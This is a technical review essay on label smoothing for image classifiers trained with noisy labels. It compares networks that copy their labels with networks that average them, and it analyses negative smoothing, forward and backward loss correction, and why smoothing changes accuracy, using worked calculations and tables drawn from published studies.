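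The good agreement on CIFAR-10 is somewhat puzzling, because the formula leaves out the mistakes a network makes even when it is trained on clean labels. Suppose ResNet18 would classify 85% of new images correctly after such training, which is plausible without data augmentation. At a = 0.95 and p = 0.9, the formula predicts a loss of 0.33 on clean held-out labels and 0.53 on noisy ones. If the network also made these mistakes with a confidence of 0.9, the losses would be about 0.95 and 1.12. Either the network was much more accurate than assumed, or it was less confident when it was wrong, or the agreement at high clean rates was looser than the description suggests.

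### Where the measured loss was lowest

A plot in the appendix shows the MNIST results in more detail and marks the lowest measured loss at each clean rate. According to its caption, the formula for smoothed test targets predicts these minima best. This is odd because the main runs used clean held-out labels, for which the theory puts the minimum at p = a. With ten classes, the two formulas give different predictions.

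| Clean rate a | Best p, clean test labels | Best p, smoothed test targets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Partial averaging could explain a minimum above the clean rate a, because the best p is then close to the network's accuracy. For example, Ketha and Ramaswamy's small convolutional network reached 87.5% accuracy on MNIST at a clean rate of 0.82, so the best p would be near 0.875. Partial averaging wouldn't explain a minimum at the uniform target for low clean rates, if the measured minima were in fact there.

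The formula can appear to fit the measurements well even if their minimum is not where it predicts, because the loss curve is shallow around its lowest point. At a = 0.8 the formula gives a loss of 0.94 at p = 0.8 and 1.08 at p = 0.95. The measured minimum could lie at p = 0.95 instead if the measured loss were only about 0.07 higher than the formula's value at p = 0.8 and about 0.07 lower at p = 0.95. The plots can therefore support the formula as a rough estimate of the loss without confirming the rule p = a.

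### Accuracy

Chen and colleagues also recorded accuracy on MNIST and were surprised to find that the weight p that gave the highest accuracy was far from the one that gave the lowest loss. Both weights increased with the clean rate, but accuracy was highest at a smaller p, which means stronger smoothing.

At clean rates of 0.85 and below, the error rate had two minima as p varied. The lower one was at a very small p, and the other was at p = 1, which means no smoothing. Practitioners normally use weights between these two. Compared with no smoothing, weights of 0.9 to 0.95 improved accuracy only when the clean rate was between about 0.9 and 1. With more noise, they reduced it by up to 8 percentage points.

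The gap between best loss and best accuracy arises partly because a network that fits its smoothed targets never has a confidence much above p. Its test loss therefore can't fall much below −ln p, which is 1.61 at p = 0.2, even if it classifies every image correctly. By comparison, a copying network with a = 0.8 and p = 0.8 gets a fifth of the images wrong but has a loss of only 0.94. Strong smoothing can therefore give better accuracy with a much worse loss, though temperature scaling after training could recover most of the difference in loss.

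This arithmetic can't explain why accuracy changes with p. A pure copying network has an accuracy of a at every p above 1/M, so its error curve would be flat. A difference of 8 points between two weights means at least one of the two networks wasn't copying in the assumed proportions.

Such a difference should also have shown up in the loss. At p = 0.95, each percentage point of accuracy changes the loss by 0.051, so 8 points change it by 0.41, compared with a predicted loss of 1.08 at a = 0.8. The loss could still match if the confidence levels were wrong in a way that compensated. For example, a network with 72% accuracy also has a loss of 1.08 if its confidence is 0.95 when it is right and 0.78 when it is wrong. Agreement on the total loss therefore doesn't show that the accuracy and the confidence each behave as the theory assumes.

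### Early stopping

Chen and colleagues also looked at accuracy in the same MNIST runs at the early-stopping point, before the networks had fitted the wrong labels. The best p at that point was widely scattered and showed no pattern. They suggested that label smoothing might be unnecessary with early stopping, but left the question for later work.

Scatter would be expected if the accuracy hardly depended on p. A network that has only learned the classes behaves much like an averaging network, which predicts the true class at every p above 1/M. On 10,000 test images, an accuracy of 98% has a standard error of 0.14 points, so chance would determine which of several weights with nearly the same accuracy scored highest.

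The result concerns only accuracy. Averaging implies a stronger claim about the test loss, that any smoothing raises it. A plot of test loss against p at the early-stopping point would have been a useful check, since at weak smoothing it should slope the opposite way from the copying curve.

### Later measurements

No later study appears to have measured test loss over a grid of clean rates and smoothing weights. The closest is probably *Rethinking Label Refurbishment* (Lu, Xu and He, 2023), which varies the smoothing rate on the same two datasets but reports accuracy rather than loss. Lu, Xu and He flipped 20% or 40% of the labels symmetrically, trained a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST and the larger ResNet34 on CIFAR-10, and ran each setting three times. Accuracy was highest at smoothing rates of 0.8 to 0.9, or p of 0.28 to 0.19. This supports the finding that very strong smoothing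 gives the best accuracy, and extends it to CIFAR-10.

The evidence that weak smoothing does harm is less consistent. In *Memorization-Dilation*, Nguyen, Levie and colleagues (2022) trained networks with nine wide hidden layers on pairs of classes from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two other image collections, with ten random seeds per setting. They replaced between 2.5% and 40% of the labels with a random class, which for two classes gives clean rates from about 0.99 down to 0.80. A smoothing rate of 0.1, or p = 0.95 with two classes, gave higher accuracy than no smoothing in almost every setting. The few exceptions were at the lowest noise levels on CIFAR-10, whereas Chen and colleagues found a benefit only at low noise. The two studies differ in the number of classes, the type of network and the use of weight decay, and any of these might explain the different results. The loss of 8 points is therefore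 better treated as a result for one network than as a general rule.

*To Smooth or Not?* (2021) found that in CIFAR-10 networks trained with 20% symmetric noise, confidence rose towards its maximum on correct predictions and fell towards its minimum on wrong ones as the smoothing rate went from positive to negative. A pure copying network would be equally confident in both, so this finding bears on the assumption of equal confidence. Lu and colleagues saw the same separation at a smoothing rate of −0.7. The evidence is clearest for negative rates, so it doesn't establish how large the gap is at the usual positive rates.

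A recent result on text is ambiguous evidence for averaging. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports that a text classifier's average confidence was 6.6 points above its accuracy with clean labels, and 4.6, 12.3 and 24.3 points below it with 10%, 20% and 40% symmetric noise, in one run each. An averaging network is underconfident when trained on noisy labels, while a copying network trained on hard targets is overconfident. But the training procedure also fitted a temperature on data with the same label errors, which alone would make a copying network underconfident. Its average confidence would match how often its predictions agree with the noisy labels. For ten classes, that rate is 8.9, 15.6 and 22.2 points below the accuracy at these three noise levels, not far from the measured gaps. Comparing the accuracies with *a* would be more informative.

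Calibration studies report test loss for smoothed networks, but usually for a single tuned smoothing rate. For example, in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, Horowitz and Gal (2026) choose each method's settings by validation loss and then compare test losses between methods. This shows how well smoothing does at its best setting on a dataset, but little about how test loss changes with the smoothing rate.

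### A sharper test

A better experiment would concentrate on weights between about 0.8 and 0.999, where copying and averaging predict very different losses, with a few runs at stronger smoothing as a check. At a = 0.8 and p = 0.95, copying predicts a loss of 1.08 and averaging predicts 0.27. For a copying network, the sampling error of the loss on 10,000 test images is only about 0.02, so even one run could be enough to distinguish the two. Identifying intermediate behaviour would take more runs, because networks trained from different starting points vary.

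A test would need to measure four quantities separately: the accuracy, the confidence in right predictions, the confidence in wrong ones, and how evenly the network spreads the remaining probability. The theory makes a definite prediction for each, and errors in one could no longer hide errors in another. Runs with clean labels at every p would give the rate of ordinary mistakes, so the predictions for noisy labels still wouldn't need fitted constants. Separate runs with noisy test labels would be unnecessary, because the expected loss on noisy labels can be calculated from the same outputs.

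The experimenter would also have to check that the networks fitted their training targets, and training for a fixed number of epochs doesn't guarantee this. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) trained a fully connected network on MNIST for 200 epochs with Adam. None of their runs with corrupted labels reached 99.9% accuracy on the training labels, so they couldn't run as planned a test that required it. With smoothed targets, a natural stopping rule would be to train until the probability the network assigns to the labelled class is within 0.01 of p for nearly all training images, including the mislabelled ones.

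Baygorrea and Gomes track memorisation by the share of mislabelled training images for which the network predicts the wrong label it was given, corrected for chance matches. At a = 0.3, a network that reproduced the mix of labels in each class without distinguishing individual images would match 7.8% of the wrong labels. The correction matters here because a network can copy without fitting every label, as ResNet-110 did. Chen, Liao and colleagues also found that a smaller network, ResNet-32, trained for only 50 epochs, picked out correct labels better than their copying formulas predict. Recording training fit and test loss after every epoch would show whether the loss formula starts to hold only once memorisation is nearly complete.

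Including a classifier that is known to average would help. In *Label Noise* (2024), a linear classifier on features from DINOv2, an image network trained without labels, scored 99.25% on CIFAR-10 with clean training labels and 99.11% with half of them flipped. The linear classifier has too few adjustable weights to memorise many individual labels. If its loss followed the averaging column as p varied, and ResNet18's followed the copying column, the two results together would be much more convincing than either alone.

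The study by Baygorrea and Gomes didn't involve smoothing, but it is a good example to follow in other respects. They used ten seeds for each noise level and wrote down ten hypotheses with numerical criteria before the main runs, of which five passed and four failed. The main runs tied the seeds for the label noise and the network's starting weights together, which mixed two sources of variation, so they added nine runs that varied the seeds separately. A test of the loss formula could vary them separately throughout and could fix in advance how large an error counts as disagreement.

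This would take little compute, at least for MNIST. Their runs each took less than two minutes on one consumer graphics card, so 300 runs (five clean rates, six smoothing weights and ten seeds) would take about ten hours.

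## When less smoothing, or negative smoothing, gives the lower loss

The rule p = a applies to a network that copies its training labels. If the network averages them instead, any smoothing raises the test loss. Weights above 1, which correspond to negative smoothing rates, could in principle remove all the damage from the noise.

### Smoothing an averaging network

An averaging network gives every new frog the average of the training frogs' smoothed targets, which is a probability of

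q = ap + (1 − a)(1 − p)/(M − 1)

for its true class, and the loss against true labels is −ln q.

With a = 0.8 and ten classes, q = 0.022 + 0.778p. Smoothing with p = 0.91 lowers q from 0.8 to 0.73 and raises the loss from 0.22 to 0.31. The loss falls as p increases, even beyond p = 1, and reaches zero at p = 1.257, where q = 1.

At that weight, the target for a frog labelled "frog" is 1.257 for frog and −0.029 for each other class. About 2.2% of the frogs are labelled "cat", and each adds 1.257 to the total for cat. The other 97.8% each subtract 0.029, and the amounts cancel. The average target is therefore exactly 1 for frog and 0 for every other class, as if every label were correct.

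### The best rate for averaging

Symmetric noise and smoothing have the same effect on an average target. Replacing a share r of the labels with random classes multiplies the true class's lead over each other class by 1 − r, and smoothing at rate s multiplies it by 1 − s. If s* is the best smoothing rate on clean data, noisy data give the same average target when

(1 − s)(1 − r) = 1 − s*.

With ε = 1 − a for the corruption rate, r equals Mε/(M − 1), and solving for s gives

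s = ((M − 1)s* − Mε)/((M − 1) − Mε).

*To Smooth or Not?* derives this rule differently. For two classes, it writes the expected loss on the noisy, smoothed labels as the sum of two terms. The first is the loss on clean data at the rate s*. The second is the loss for the wrong class minus the loss for the true class, multiplied by ε − s*/2 + (1 − 2ε)s/2. This difference in losses is large when the network is confidently right, so training penalises correct confidence if the multiplier is positive. The rule sets s so that the multiplier is zero.

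The table compares the best smoothing rates for ten classes.

| Clean rate a | Copying | Averaging, s* = 0 | Averaging, s* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.06 | −0.06 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | −0.29 | −0.16 |
| 0.60 | 0.44 | −0.80 | −0.62 |
| 0.40 | 0.67 | −2.00 | −1.70 |
| 0.20 | 0.89 | −8.00 | −7.10 |

More noise calls for more smoothing if the network copies and for less if it averages.

*Free Lunch for Domain Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies the two-class rule to a network that learns to tell which dataset an image came from. The best weight on the given label is p = (p* − ε)/(1 − 2ε), where p* is the best weight on clean data and ε is the noise rate. If p* is 0.9, the best weight is 0.944 with 5% noise, 1 (no smoothing) with 10%, and 1.167 (negative smoothing) with 20%. The paper recommends smoothing partly as a remedy for wrong dataset labels, but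 under its formula, more noise reduces the best amount of smoothing whenever p* is above one half.

Both derivations average the loss over all the labels an image might have received while holding the network's output for that image fixed. That is reasonable if a single label barely affects the output, but a network that memorises its labels would have produced a different output for a different label. Liu (2021), in *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, calls this the memorization paradox and raises it as an objection to similar proofs for loss correction. The rule for s therefore applies only to networks that average over labels instead of memorising them.

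### Why negative weights are hard to train with

For a single image, cross-entropy with negative weights has no minimum. With ten classes and a smoothing rate of −0.1, a correctly labelled image of a frog has a target of 1.09 for frog and −0.01 for each other class. The loss is −1.09 times the logarithm of the frog probability, plus 0.01 times the sum of the other nine logarithms. As those nine probabilities approach zero, their logarithms, and so the loss, fall without limit. If each of the nine is 0.0001, the loss is −0.83, and if each is 10⁻⁸, it is −1.66.

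During training, the gradient's push on the frog score equals the target minus the current probability. With a hard target, this push fades as the probability approaches 1, but with a target of 1.09 it never drops below 0.09, so the gap between the frog score and the others keeps growing at a steady pace. For a network that copies, the loss on each confident mistake is about equal to this gap. At a = 0.8, each additional unit of the gap adds 0.2 to the test loss.

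Averaging avoids this problem and keeps the loss bounded if the average weight on every wrong class is zero or more, which requires s to be at least −r/(1 − r). When s* = 0, this lower limit is also the best rate for averaging.

A small experiment in *To Smooth or Not?* on Waveform, a two-class dataset, shows the limit. Training without smoothing gave a loss of 0.18 on clean labels. The table gives the loss on noisy labels at each smoothing rate.

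| Smoothing rate | 10% noise | 20% noise | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| −0.25 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| −0.67 | −28 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| −1.5 | −61,893 | −95 | 0.19 |

The rule gives rates of −0.25, −0.67 and −1.5 for the three noise levels. The loss is close to the clean value of 0.18 at each of these rates, but it collapses at the next more negative rate. The classifier must have averaged over many labels, because otherwise the loss would have collapsed at every negative rate.

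In a finite dataset, the weights never cancel exactly. With a = 0.8 and ten classes, the ideal rate requires at least 111 of the 5,000 training frogs to be labelled "cat". If only 105 are, the average weight on cat is about −0.002, and the loss again has no minimum. At least one of the nine wrong classes will almost always fall short, so a rate slightly closer to zero is safer.

Another solution is to replace the logarithm. In *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, Hu and Ma (2026) also subtract the losses for the other classes from the loss for the labelled class, but they build these losses from functions with a finite slope everywhere, so the total can't fall without limit. If each of the other classes has a weight of −1/(M − 1) relative to the labelled class, the losses for all M possible labels add up to a constant. By the formula of Lemire Paquin and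 colleagues, symmetric noise then only rescales the expected loss and adds a constant, so the best classifier stays the same and training doesn't require knowing the noise rate.

### Negative smoothing on CIFAR-10 and other data

The main experiments in *To Smooth or Not?* used a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 with symmetric label noise. They measured accuracy, which is only indirect evidence about the test loss.

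| Smoothing rate | 20% noise | 40% noise | 60% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 88.9% | 81.5% | 73.2% |
| 0 | 85.1% | 80.4% | 75.3% |
| −0.4 | 87.6% | 81.6% | 76.0% |
| −0.8 | 88.5% | 81.6% | 76.2% |
| −2 | 88.8% | 83.6% | 76.1% |
| −6 | 88.9% | 84.5% | 77.4% |

Negative rates improved accuracy at every noise level, while strong positive smoothing helped at 20% and 40% noise and hurt at 60%. The rule with s* = 0 gives rates of −0.29, −0.8 and −2 for these three noise levels, but the best result always came at −6, the most negative rate tried. At 40% noise, the rule's rate of −0.8 did slightly worse than a positive rate of 0.6, which reached 82.1%.

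Very negative rates also differ less than they appear to. Relative to the weight of the labelled class, each other class has a weight of −0.071 at s = −2 and −0.094 at s = −6, and this ratio never falls below −0.111. Below about s = −2, a more negative rate mostly makes the steps larger.

The training procedure makes these results harder to interpret. Negative smoothing usually failed when used from the start, so the experimenters first warmed up the network with 120 epochs of ordinary cross-entropy. They then trained it with the smoothed loss for 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.000001. The table reports the better result from this procedure and direct training. In a test with 20% asymmetric noise and a smoothing rate of −0.4, accuracy was 89.6% with the warm-up and 19.7% without it.

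In the second stage, negative smoothing made only small adjustments to a network that cross-entropy had already trained. With batches of 128 images, 100 epochs are about 39,000 steps, and their learning rates add up to 0.039, which is less than the 0.1 used for a single step at the start of the warm-up. A more negative smoothing rate also makes the steps larger, so some of its apparent advantage may come from moving the network further.

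The network also seems to have been closer to averaging than to copying. With 60% noise and no smoothing, it reached 75.3% accuracy, whereas pure copying would have given at most 40%. By contrast, the accuracies Hu and Ma report for plain cross-entropy are close to what copying would give. The predictions below come from applying the earlier formula for copying with ordinary mistakes to their accuracy of 90.4% on clean labels.

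| Symmetric noise | Measured accuracy | Copying prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 74.8% | 72.6% |
| 40% | 58.1% | 54.7% |
| 60% | 38.8% | 36.8% |
| 80% | 19.2% | 18.9% |

The shorter warm-up and the choice of epoch may each explain part of the difference between the two papers. In a related comparison, *To Smooth or Not?* lists the best accuracy each method achieved, which the network may have reached before it memorised its labels. An advantage for negative rates at that stage doesn't carry over to a network that has fitted every label.

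The rule did much better on AG News, a collection of news texts in four classes. With 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% noise, the rates it gives for s* = 0 led to accuracies of 88.0%, 87.8%, 87.2% and 86.4%. Without smoothing, accuracy was 87.8%, 86.8%, 85.2% and 82.4% at those noise levels, and 88.2% with clean labels. Only one other rate beat the rule's at any noise level, by 0.05 points. With 10% noise, however, using the rate meant for 40% cut accuracy to 74.8%. An averaging classifier would show this pattern, because its loss becomes unbounded just past the ideal rate.

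When the label errors were made by people, the sign of the smoothing rate made little difference to accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with labels from one online worker per image, the best positive rate gave 89.8% accuracy and the best negative rate 90.3%, compared with 85.0% for plain cross-entropy.

### Backward and forward correction

Negative smoothing is closely related to loss correction. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) describes two versions of loss correction. Backward correction changes the losses, as in the two-class formula from Subramanyam and colleagues, and forward correction changes the network's outputs during training.

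For symmetric noise, Lukasik and colleagues compare smoothing with backward correction by writing each as a matrix that gives the weight of each class's loss for each label. Here I is the identity matrix and J is the matrix with a 1 in every entry.

| Method | Matrix |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | I |
| Label smoothing | (1 − s)I + (s/M)J |
| Backward correction | (1/(1 − r))I − (r/((1 − r)M))J |

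Smoothing adds a multiple of J, so it encourages a low average loss over all the classes. Backward correction subtracts a multiple of J and therefore encourages a high average loss.

The noise matrix T is (1 − r)I + (r/M)J, which is the smoothing matrix at s = r, the best rate for a copying network. Backward correction uses the inverse of T, which is the smoothing matrix at s = −r/(1 − r), the best rate for an averaging network. For ten classes and a = 0.8, the inverse gives a weight of 1.257 to the observed label and −0.029 to each other label.

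Patrini and colleagues extend the two-class result to any number of classes, showing that the backward-corrected loss, averaged over the noise, equals the loss on clean labels. They also note that this corrected loss can be negative and that inverting T can cause numerical trouble. As a remedy, they suggest mixing T with the identity matrix before inverting it. An equal mix would lower the weight of 1.257 to about 1.11.

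Forward correction multiplies the output probabilities by the noise matrix before comparing them with the given label. For an image labelled "cat", the loss with a = 0.8 and ten classes is

−ln(0.022 + 0.778 × cat probability).

The forward-corrected loss is bounded between 0.22 and 3.81. In Patrini and colleagues' experiments, forward correction did better than backward correction.

Both methods work perfectly for an averaging network. Under forward correction, its training loss is lowest when the corrected outputs match the mix of noisy labels, which happens when the network gives the true class a probability of 1. But a network that can fit each label separately gets a lower training loss by ignoring the true classes. If it gives every label a probability of 1, including the wrong ones, its corrected loss is 0.22 on every image, compared with 0.94, the entropy of the noisy labels, for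 an averaging network.

*Label Noise: Correcting the Forward-Correction* (2023) finds that networks overfit under forward correction. It proposes stopping the training loss from falling below the minimum that the noise implies, which is 0.94 in this example.

A calibration test by Lukasik and colleagues is also evidence of partial copying. They trained ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100 with 20% symmetric noise and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy on test images. The gap was 0.111 with ordinary training. With the correction parameter set to 0.2, it was 0.165 for forward correction and 0.266 for backward correction. Correction would have improved the calibration of an averaging network by removing the underconfidence that noise causes. These networks instead became more confident in the wrong training labels as well as the right ones.

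Memorising the labels would also make the usual estimates of the noise rates wrong. To estimate how often frogs receive each label, Patrini and colleagues take an image that is almost certainly a frog and use the network's output for it. This requires the outputs to equal the noisy-label probabilities. A network that has memorised its labels gives nearly all the probability to one class, so the estimated noise matrix would be close to the identity and the correction would barely change the loss.

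### Is the best smoothing the same as forward correction?

Chen and colleagues base their claim that smoothing is equivalent to forward correction on a network that is trained with forward correction and fits its noisy labels exactly. Such a network gives each noisy label a probability of 1. Multiplying this output by the noise matrix gives 0.8 for that label and 0.022 for each other class. These values match the smoothed target at p = 0.8, so the loss is the same under both methods.

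But the equality holds only if the test loss uses the output after multiplication by the noise matrix. Forward correction normally applies that matrix only during training, because the multiplied output predicts noisy labels, while the network's own output is meant to predict the true class. Computing the test loss from the network's own output gives a very different result, as the table shows for a = 0.8 and ten classes after unlimited training.

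| Method | Test loss if the network copies | Test loss if it averages |
|---|---|---|
| Hard targets | no limit | 0.22 |
| Smoothing, p = 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Forward correction, own output | no limit | 0.00 |
| Forward correction, output times noise matrix | 0.94 | 0.22 |
| Backward correction | no limit | 0.00 |

If the network copies, forward correction alone is no better than hard targets, and the 0.94 comes entirely from softening the output afterwards. If it averages, smoothing at p = 0.8 has a higher loss than either version of forward correction.

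*To Smooth or Not?* makes nearly the opposite claim, that backward and forward correction are both special cases of negative smoothing when the noise is symmetric. This is exactly true for backward correction, because the two losses have the same weights. The proof for forward correction assumes that the corrected loss, averaged over the noise, equals the clean loss. Patrini and colleagues prove only that the two losses have the same minimiser, which they describe as a weaker property.

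For example, suppose there are two classes, a = 0.8, and the network gives the true class a probability of 0.9. The clean loss and the average backward-corrected loss are both 0.105, while the average forward-corrected loss is 0.510. Both average corrected losses are lowest when the true class gets a probability of 1, but their gradients differ before that point. On a single image, only the backward-corrected loss can fall without limit.

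The accuracies in the paper are inconclusive. With 60% noise on CIFAR-10, backward correction reached 71.5%, forward correction 74.0% and the supposedly equivalent negative smoothing 75.8%. The paper attributes the gaps to differences in warm-up, tuning and noise-rate estimation. The smoothing rate was also −1.5, although exact equivalence with ten classes requires −2.

### Between copying and averaging

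A two-class calculation connects the two limits. Suppose a network's prediction for a new image is the average of the smoothed labels of the k training images nearest to it. All k neighbours belong to the new image's true class, and each is labelled correctly with probability a = 0.8, independently of the others. The network copies a single smoothed label when k = 1 and averages over many when k is very large.

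For k = 3 there are four cases.

| Correct labels among the three | Probability of the case | Output for the true class |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.512 | p |
| 2 | 0.384 | (1 + p)/3 |
| 1 | 0.096 | (2 − p)/3 |
| 0 | 0.008 | 1 − p |

The test loss is the average of −ln(output) over these cases. Without smoothing it is infinite, but only because of the last case, in which all three labels are wrong. That case occurs just 0.8% of the time, so only a small amount of smoothing is needed, and the best weight is p = 0.987.

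The next table repeats the calculation for other values of k. The last column is for backward correction, which here means p = 1.333. Some of the averages then fall outside the range 0 to 1, so the calculation keeps them between 0.001 and 0.999.

| Neighbours k | Best p, up to 1 | Loss at best p | Loss at p = 0.8 | Loss with backward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.38 |
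| 2 | 0.941 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.987 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.9995 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| 10 | almost 1 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Very many | 1 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.00 |

The best weight moves quickly towards 1 as neighbours are added, because each one makes it five times less likely that all the labels are wrong. Even a little averaging therefore removes most of the need for smoothing. Correction becomes better than smoothing at about three neighbours, though this number depends on the caps.

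Liu analyses a similar model, in which an image appears several times in the training set with independent labels and the network outputs the proportions of those labels. For two classes, correction gives a lower error than smoothing if most of the image's labels are right, and a higher one if most are wrong. At 20% noise, most labels are wrong for 20% of images that appear once, 10% of those that appear three times and 6% of those that appear five times. Liu concludes that smoothing is safer for rare images and correction is better for common ones.

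Liu instead measures error as the chance that a class drawn according to the output probabilities is wrong. This averages 1 − q for any number of neighbours, so smoothing increases it even for a copying network, from 0.20 at p = 1 to 0.32 at p = 0.8. The case for smoothing a copying network therefore depends on using cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes much more heavily than less confident ones.

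The calculation also qualifies the earlier suggestion that the best p for a partly averaging network is close to its accuracy. With k = 3 the network is right 89.6% of the time, but p = 0.896 gives a loss of 0.35, against 0.30 at p = 0.987. The earlier estimate assumed equal confidence in every prediction. Here the network is less confident when its neighbours disagree, which is also when it makes most of its mistakes, so it needs less smoothing.

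Real networks don't have a fixed k. They pool many labels early in training and rely on fewer as they memorise, and some images have more close matches than others. If k is unknown, moderate smoothing is a reasonable compromise. In this example, the loss at p = 0.9 is at most 0.08 higher than at the best weight up to 1, whatever the number of neighbours. The gap can reach 0.16 at p = 0.8, and 0.88 at p = 0.999 if the network copies.

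## Why smoothing changes accuracy as well as loss

Whether a network copies or averages, smoothing at any weight above 1/M changes its confidence but not its predictions. Yet accuracy changes in experiments, as in the MNIST runs, where the weight that gave the best accuracy was far from the one that gave the best loss. Smoothing must therefore also affect what the network learns from the images, and researchers have proposed several mechanisms to explain how.

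### Accuracy with 20% noise

Lukasik and colleagues trained residual networks with 32 and 56 layers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 20% symmetric noise. The table gives their accuracy on true test labels, averaged over five runs, with the smoothing rate and the correction parameter both set to 0.1.

| Dataset and network | Hard targets | Smoothing | Forward correction | Backward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
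| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 80.4% | 84.0% | 80.8% | 77.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 78.0% | 81.0% | 79.7% | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 | 57.1% | 60.7% | 61.3% | 53.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 54.9% | 59.0% | 60.0% | 52.3% |

Smoothing raised accuracy by 3.0 to 4.1 points in every row, and rates well above 0.2 raised it further. The gain was smaller on ImageNet, where a 50-layer network's accuracy rose from 70.9% with hard targets to 71.6% at s = 0.2, then fell to 70.6% at s = 0.6. The best forward correction reached 73.4%.

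The network's predictions on the training images show where the improvement came from. For ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100, Lukasik and colleagues counted how often the network predicted a mislabelled image's true class and how often it predicted the wrong label it was trained on.

| Smoothing rate | Correctly labelled images: true class | Mislabelled images: true class | Mislabelled images: given label | Mislabelled images: neither |
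|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.8% | 39.9% | 17.9% | 42.2% |
| 0.1 | 88.0% | 48.6% | 12.3% | 39.2% |
| 0.2 | 88.3% | 53.0% | 8.3% | 38.7% |

Smoothing at s = 0.2 more than halved the share of wrong labels that the network reproduced. It also helped with mislabelled images that the network had previously put in a third class. Even with hard targets, the network had fitted fewer than a fifth of the wrong labels, so it was far from the state that the copying formulas describe, and smoothing could still change how much it memorised.

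Calibration didn't improve along with accuracy. The average gap between confidence and accuracy on test images was 0.111 with hard targets, 0.108 at s = 0.1 and 0.156 at s = 0.2. A network with 57% accuracy and nearly full confidence would have had a gap of about 0.43, so the smaller gap here is further evidence that this network wasn't simply copying. The measure doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but the rise at s = 0.2 probably means that the network had become underconfident, since smoothing lowers confidence and accuracy was rising.

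Lukasik and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carries over to a second network, the student, trained on the first network's outputs instead of the labels. On CIFAR-100, training the first network with smoothed labels raised the student's accuracy by 0.5 points with 32 layers and 1.3 points with 56. The reported gains on CIFAR-10 are much larger, at 6.5 and 9.1 points, but the accuracies given for students of networks trained without smoothing match those listed elsewhere for ordinary training without a student. The table may therefore use the wrong baseline for CIFAR-10, so the CIFAR-100 figures are safer to rely on.

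### Smoothing as shrinkage

Smoothing adds a penalty to the ordinary loss. Up to a constant factor, the smoothed loss on an image is

loss for the given label + [s/((1 − s)M)] × sum of the losses for all M classes.

The sum is lowest when the network gives every class the same score, so the penalty pulls the scores together. With ten classes, the penalty's coefficient is 0.011 at s = 0.1 and 0.9 at s = 0.9.

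Lukasik and colleagues prove that for a linear classifier, whose scores are weighted sums of the inputs, the penalty is lowest when all the weights are zero. They suggest that smoothing therefore works like weight decay, which limits how closely a model can fit individual labels.

They illustrate this with two well-separated clouds of points. Flipping 5% of the labels in one cloud pulled the boundary of a logistic regression towards that cloud. Smoothing and ordinary weight decay each moved it back towards its correct position. But only one cloud had flipped labels. Symmetric errors would have pulled the boundary equally from both sides, so the example doesn't explain the CIFAR results.

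Shrinkage alone need not change any prediction. In linear regression on centred data, smoothing multiplies every weight by 1 − s, a result that Lukasik and colleagues also derive. All the scores shrink by the same factor, so the highest stays the highest. To improve accuracy, smoothing would have to shrink the network's response to the peculiarities of single images more than its response to patterns shared by a whole class.

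*A Gift from Label Smoothing* (Ko, Yi and Yun, 2022) extends the argument to deep networks. It splits a network into a part that computes features (the outputs of the last hidden layer) and a fixed linear classifier that turns the features into scores. The smoothing penalty is lowest when all the features are zero. If they are zero on a growing number of training images, and the network is smooth enough, its sensitivity to small changes in those images also approaches zero. A less sensitive network would be less able to give a mislabelled frog a different class from the frogs around it. In a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, both the size of the features and their sensitivity fell as the smoothing rate rose.

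The theorem describes the minimum of the penalty by itself, where the network ignores its input, but real training balances the penalty against fitting the labels. Zero features are the only minimum if the classifier has at most M − 1 features. That limit is nine for CIFAR-10, and ResNet-34 has 512 features. The measurements leave the same question open as the linear example, because halving every feature would halve the sensitivity without changing any prediction.

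An exact solution for clean labels shows how little shrinkage may do. Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, analyse a model in which training can place the features of each image anywhere, subject to weight decay. At the optimum, the labelled class's score exceeds each other score by

ln(M/(s + w) − M + 1),

where w depends on the strength of the weight decay and the size of the dataset. Smoothing and weight decay enter only through their sum, so in this model they are interchangeable. With w = 0, s = 0.1 and ten classes, the gap is 4.5, as in the simple calculation for a single image. Changing s rescales the solution but leaves the arrangement of the classes as it was. Any effect on accuracy has to come from something that the model leaves out, such as noise or the network's limited freedom to place its features.

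### Memorised errors spread the classes out

Nguyen and colleagues include both of these. They start from neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in training. The features of training images with the same label converge almost to a single point, and the points for different classes move as far apart as possible.

Wrong labels interfere with this. A frog labelled "cat" looks like other frogs, so a network would naturally place it among them. To fit the label, the network has to move it to the cats, which also disturbs similar images. The features of new frogs then spread out, an effect Nguyen and colleagues call dilation, and more new frogs fall on the wrong side of a class boundary.

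They measured both quantities in the two-class networks whose accuracies were compared earlier with the MNIST runs. They defined memorisation as the total distance between the features of the corrupted training images and the centre of the test images from their true class, and dilation as the spread within classes relative to the distance between them. As long as memorisation was moderate, it was roughly linear in the square root of dilation, with the same line for hard and smoothed targets. But at a given noise level, the smoothed networks memorised less, and so their classes spread less.

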